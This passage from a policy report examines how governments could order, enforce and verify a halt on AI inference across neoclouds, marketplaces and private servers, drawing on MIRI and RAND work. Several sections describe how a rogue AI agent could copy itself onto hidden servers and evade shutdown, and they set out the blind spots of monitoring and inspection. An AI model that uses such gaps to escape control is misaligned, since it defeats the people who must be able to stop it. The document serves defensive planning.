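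Other differences favour the operators. McColo's upstream providers acted on a journalist's evidence of crime. In a voluntary halt, a network would probably refuse to disconnect a neocloud, for the same contractual reasons a landlord would. Even in a compulsory halt, the neocloud's other customers would have done nothing wrong. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* describes objections to the seizure of one server from Autistici/Inventati, including concern about American law's reach into Europe. Wiping the data of several thousand ordinary businesses would cause far more anger.

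AI hosting also lacks monitoring groups like those that have watched for spam and malware for two decades. Spamhaus and ELLIO can see a rogue host's activity because its customers send traffic to strangers. A server running a halted model for a few private users sends no such traffic, so decoy computers would not detect it. Police have no specialist units with experience of finding AI servers.

Bulletproof hosts are an extreme group, though, because their customers pay them to ignore the authorities. Most neoclouds have lenders, well-known customers and staff who would not want to go to prison. A planner should expect a small minority of neoclouds to behave like Stark at first, and perhaps more as GPU rents rise.

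### What a planner should copy

The first priority is to keep the timing of a halt order secret, because a provider with a 1-gigabit connection could send out 83 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 12 days. Operators should know well in advance how an order works and whom to call with questions, but not its date or targets. If an agent has broken into a provider, the order should go by telephone, since the agent might be able to read the provider's email.

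A voluntary halt can't be kept secret in this way, because somebody has to negotiate it. But providers could sign agreements months ahead that take effect when they receive an agreed signal. Starting the halt would then require only the signal, and most of the hosts likely to refuse would already be known because they hadn't signed.

An order against a host that refuses to comply should cover its parent company, its sister companies and anyone who takes over its servers or customers. It should reach the landlord and the upstream networks in the same hour. Other large networks need notice too, or one of them may unknowingly reconnect the host, as Telia apparently did. If the host has branches in several countries, their governments have to act together. Otherwise the business can move to a country that has not acted, as Aeza's did.

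The order should also forbid the host from selling or moving its servers. The RIPE NCC, Europe's registry of internet addresses, already imposes a similar restriction on addresses. Domain Brief's *Das RIPE NCC friert erstmals Adressen vieler russischer Inhaber ein* reports that in September 2026 the registry froze the registrations of 28 Russian holders under EU sanctions. They can keep using their addresses but can't transfer them or get more. Such a freeze would have come too late for Stark, which moved its main network four days before it was sanctioned. A halt law would therefore need to allow a temporary freeze while the authorities prepare the full order.

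Police should secure the machines before the operator can erase its records. In October 2026, Dutch police took dozens of servers from an unnamed bulletproof host in Limburg and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers, according to *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026). If a halt covered one open-weight model, a list like that would show who might try to restart it elsewhere. The police could give lawful customers copies of their files, which would remove one of the better arguments against the seizure.

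The planner also needs money and staff for a second round, and probably a third. FireEye lost control of Srizbi's bots because it could not afford to keep registering web addresses. Authorities took 141 days to sanction Aeza's British successor and 363 to raid Stark's Dutch one, while a customer with a spare server can restart a halted model within hours. A halt law could let officials extend an order to a successor on the day they find it, using evidence such as the same serial numbers or building. A court would then review the decision within a week.

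## Checking whether the halt holds

After the halt orders go out, a planner has to find out what is still running. Test requests can show within hours whether public services have stopped, and power meters and inspectors can confirm over the following weeks that large sites are off. But no available method could show that a particular open-weight model had stopped running everywhere. If 1% of the computing power outside the hyperscalers kept running, more than 7,000 servers could each still hold a copy of it.

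### The first hours

The first evidence will be the operators' own confirmations, and some will be wrong even when the operator is honest. OpenAI stopped its research model on 25 July and found a checkpoint still handling traffic four days later. Each operator should therefore give details that an inspector can check later, such as the servers' serial numbers and the time they stopped. Silence is harder to interpret, because a small company that doesn't answer on a Sunday may have refused or may not have seen the message.

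Test requests are better evidence. Before the halt, the planner should open ordinary paid accounts with every known provider of the model, and after the deadline request a short answer from each one every few minutes. These requests should go directly to the provider, because a router might send them to a different one. An answer means the provider is still running the model, unless it is now offering a different model under the same name. An error message means only that this customer can't use the model.

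Routers also publish some useful figures. OpenRouter's *List all endpoints for a model* describes a lookup that gives each provider's status and its response times over the last 30 minutes. A reading taken ten minutes after the deadline may therefore reflect requests from before it. OpenRouter's *Data API* gives live daily token counts for the 50 most used models and combines the rest in a single row. A halted model that fell to 51st place would no longer have its own count, even if people were still using it. The counts also leave out private models and customers who don't allow providers to keep their data.

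A planner needs to know what normal traffic looks like to interpret a change. On an ordinary day in August, Vantage saw no traffic at 21 of OpenRouter's 103 providers, so a provider with no traffic during a halt may have had no customers before it. OpenRouter's total traffic rose 37% in October, or about 1% a day, which could easily hide a small leak.

If the router delists the model, the public figures for it will presumably disappear too. The planner should ask the router to keep a private count of requests that name the model, and should also look for any new model whose traffic jumps just after the deadline, since a provider may be selling the halted model under another name.

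### The first days

Displaced customers will look for other machines, and some of that search will be visible on marketplaces. By default, though, a Vast.ai search returns only verified machines that are available to rent, according to the site's *search offers* page. If the number of eight-chip servers on offer falls, hosts may have withdrawn them or customers may have rented them all. These are opposite results for a halt, and only the marketplace's own rental records can show which one happened. Vast.ai also lets users track a data centre by an ID number, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *ClusterMAX 2.0 Bronze*, so an outsider could notice that a site had returned to the marketplace but couldn't tell who owned it.

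Rental prices are just as ambiguous. SemiAnalysis publishes hourly rental indexes for three Nvidia chips, drawn from large clouds, neoclouds, marketplaces and middlemen. A steep rise during a halt would suggest that chips had left the market while customers were still trying to rent them. But Tunguz reported that B200 rents more than doubled last spring, when there was no halt. A flat price could mean that customers had accepted the halt, or that few providers had stopped.

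Token-paid networks leave public records, but these can overstate or understate how much the networks are serving customers. Gonka's blockchain would go on recording payments to hosts that passed its computing tests but served no customers. On Chutes, customers could still get answers while Bittensor's chain recorded nothing. A host that sold access privately would leave no trace on either network.

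### The first weeks

Electricity use is good evidence that a large site has closed. If a building's demand drops from 20 megawatts to two, most of its servers must be off, and nobody has to go inside to check. Electricity use is much weaker evidence about a single server. One server with eight B300s needs about 17 kilowatts, which is less than 1% of the load at a site with 1,000 chips, so ordinary changes in cooling could hide it. Power use also doesn't show which model is running, so it will be nearly useless if the halt covers only one open-weight model, because most servers will stay on for permitted work.

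Inspectors can look at the machines, but they can't visit them all. The 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the hyperscalers would fill 725,000 eight-chip H100 servers. The table shows what inspectors can rule out with 95% confidence if they pick servers at random and find none running the halted system.

| Servers inspected | What a clean result rules out |
|---|---|
| 300 | 7,250 or more still running |
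| 3,000 | 725 or more |
| 188,000 | 10 or more |
| 689,000 | Even one |

A few hundred visits are therefore enough to check that a halt has ended mass use, but no realistic number could prove that the last copy is gone. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose from a complete register and that servers stay off after they leave. Seals and repeat visits would help ensure that the servers stay off.

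The register matters most for machines that a company or laboratory owns and uses privately. Because the owner doesn't sell access to them, these machines don't appear in router traffic, marketplace listings, rental prices or token records, and test requests can't reach them. The planner has to rely on the owner's word, chip sales records, power use, inspections and tips from staff.

### If 1% kept running

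One per cent of the 5.8 million H100-equivalents in stock at the end of 2025 is 58,000, or 7,250 servers with eight H100s or H200s each. Each server could hold a copy of a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.6. H200 servers working in pairs could run 3,625 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the chips were all B300s, which count as about 2.3 H100s each, there would be about 3,150 servers, but each could run K3.1 Pro alone. By mid-2026, 1% of the stock was probably closer to 90,000 H100-equivalents.

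This residual capacity is negligible for a halt on all advanced inference, since it is 0.4% of what the hyperscalers owned. At eight coding sessions per B300 server, it could serve about 25,000 sessions at once, while OpenRouter alone has over 10 million users.

The same 1% would be a serious failure if the halt covered one open-weight model and was meant to keep it from a group that needed only one or two servers. Most of the 7,250 might be doing something harmless, but their owners could switch any of them to the halted model within an hour or two.

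Small clouds, GPU marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks matter for a closed model only if its weights have leaked. The planner should count the requests that still succeed at the developer and its cloud partners, and that count should be zero. If the weights have leaked, the planner faces much the same problem as with an open-weight model.

An attempt to stop all copies of an AI agent could fail if even one remained hidden on the 7,250 servers, because that copy could make more. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing copies by their internet addresses or with tools that recognise AI-written text. They think this could work if the copies are in a few data centres but may be "effectively impossible" if they have spread to many home computers.

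### What MIRI's plans require

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours a long international halt on frontier AI, graded how ready the technology for such a halt was. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Method | Readiness |
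|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Periodic inspections of data centres | High |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | High |
| Deciding which data centres need monitoring | Medium |
| Moving chips into a few declared data centres | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Monitoring through software | Low |
| Monitoring consumer computers | Low |

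The grades are preliminary and cover only the technology. Inspections get a "high" even though no country has a trained force of inspectors for AI data centres. Most of the low grades are for tools that would help with small operators, such as chips that report their location so that nobody has to search for them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the same institute, would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Governments would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of suspected sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

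Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary scheme because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They also argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, and the 1% example supports this.

Their limit would still be too loose for a halt on inference, because the agreement mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models. Sixteen H200s in two linked servers are exactly at the limit, and they can run K3.1 Pro. If the 7,250 leftover servers were kept in separate pairs, all of them would be legal. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. To cover K2.6, the limit would have to be below eight H100-equivalents, which would add many universities and small firms to the inspectors' list.

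MIRI's *Summary* of its wider strategy argues that governments should start building an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI) even if they don't yet agree that they need to use it. Building it could take years. A register of servers would be useful under any version of the plan, so it seems a sensible place to start.

### Measures of last resort

If copies of a dangerous system had spread too widely to find, a government might consider measures that affect the whole world at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer (2025) assessed three such measures and judged that none was likely to be reliable.

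One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The most practical target is the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numerical ones that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run its 13 root servers. But stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be harder, because there are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned.

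Even a successful internet shutdown would only keep the copies from spreading, and people would then have to find and delete them offline. The planner would also be unable to check the halt with test requests, router figures or most operators' confirmations, while a model on a private server could keep running.

The third measure is to release other AI programs that hunt down the copies or compete with them for computing power. Vermeer considers this more promising than the first two, but speculative, and these programs might also get out of control. Where the authorities can identify the target, Vermeer prefers more local steps such as cutting a data centre's power, but these again depend on knowing where the machines are.

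### Drills

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour RAND exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's security advisers. They first responded to a huge cyberattack, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading worldwide. Participants wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither the plan nor the means. They also wanted to be able to shut down specific systems, because shutting down everything would do so much harm.

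In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also for RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write procedures for escalating an incident and practise them regularly. A halt also needs thresholds, so before it begins, the planner should decide how much remaining capacity would justify a second round of orders.

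ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes a drill in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for any company that didn't. The provider with 1,000 B300s would lose only about $420 of income, plus whatever it lost while its models reloaded. The drill would show who can receive and obey an order, and whether routers send requests to providers that missed the order. But five minutes is too short to show whether work moves to new servers, since restarting K2.6 elsewhere takes at least 15 minutes.

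A smaller but longer exercise could test that. Suppose five neoclouds and one marketplace agree to halt a harmless open-weight model for a day, knowing the month but not the hour. Beforehand, the planner rents 20 eight-chip H200 servers from them under ordinary customer names and starts the model on each, disguising some of the copies. At late-November prices, this would cost about $25,000. When the operators shut a copy down, a team of testers tries to restart it with another participant. Reasonable standards for failure might be:

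| Measurement | Failure |
|---|---|
| Time until a person replies | Over an hour at any operator |
| Planted copies | Any still answering after two hours |
| Confirmations | Any operator reports success while a planted copy is running on its machines |
| Harmless work | Operators stop more than 5% of other customers' rentals |
| Restarts | Testers get a stopped copy running again with another participant |

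An hour is a long time to allow, because someone with a spare server could have moved K2.6 by then. The planner could tolerate one or two missed copies if the halt covers only mass use, but none if the aim is to stop every copy.

Companies that volunteer for a drill are likely to be better prepared than the rest, so the results would be close to a best case. The sample is also small. Even if the operators found all 20 planted copies, they could be missing up to 14% of such copies, at 95% confidence. Planting 60 would cost about $75,000 and, if the operators found them all, would lower that limit to 5%.
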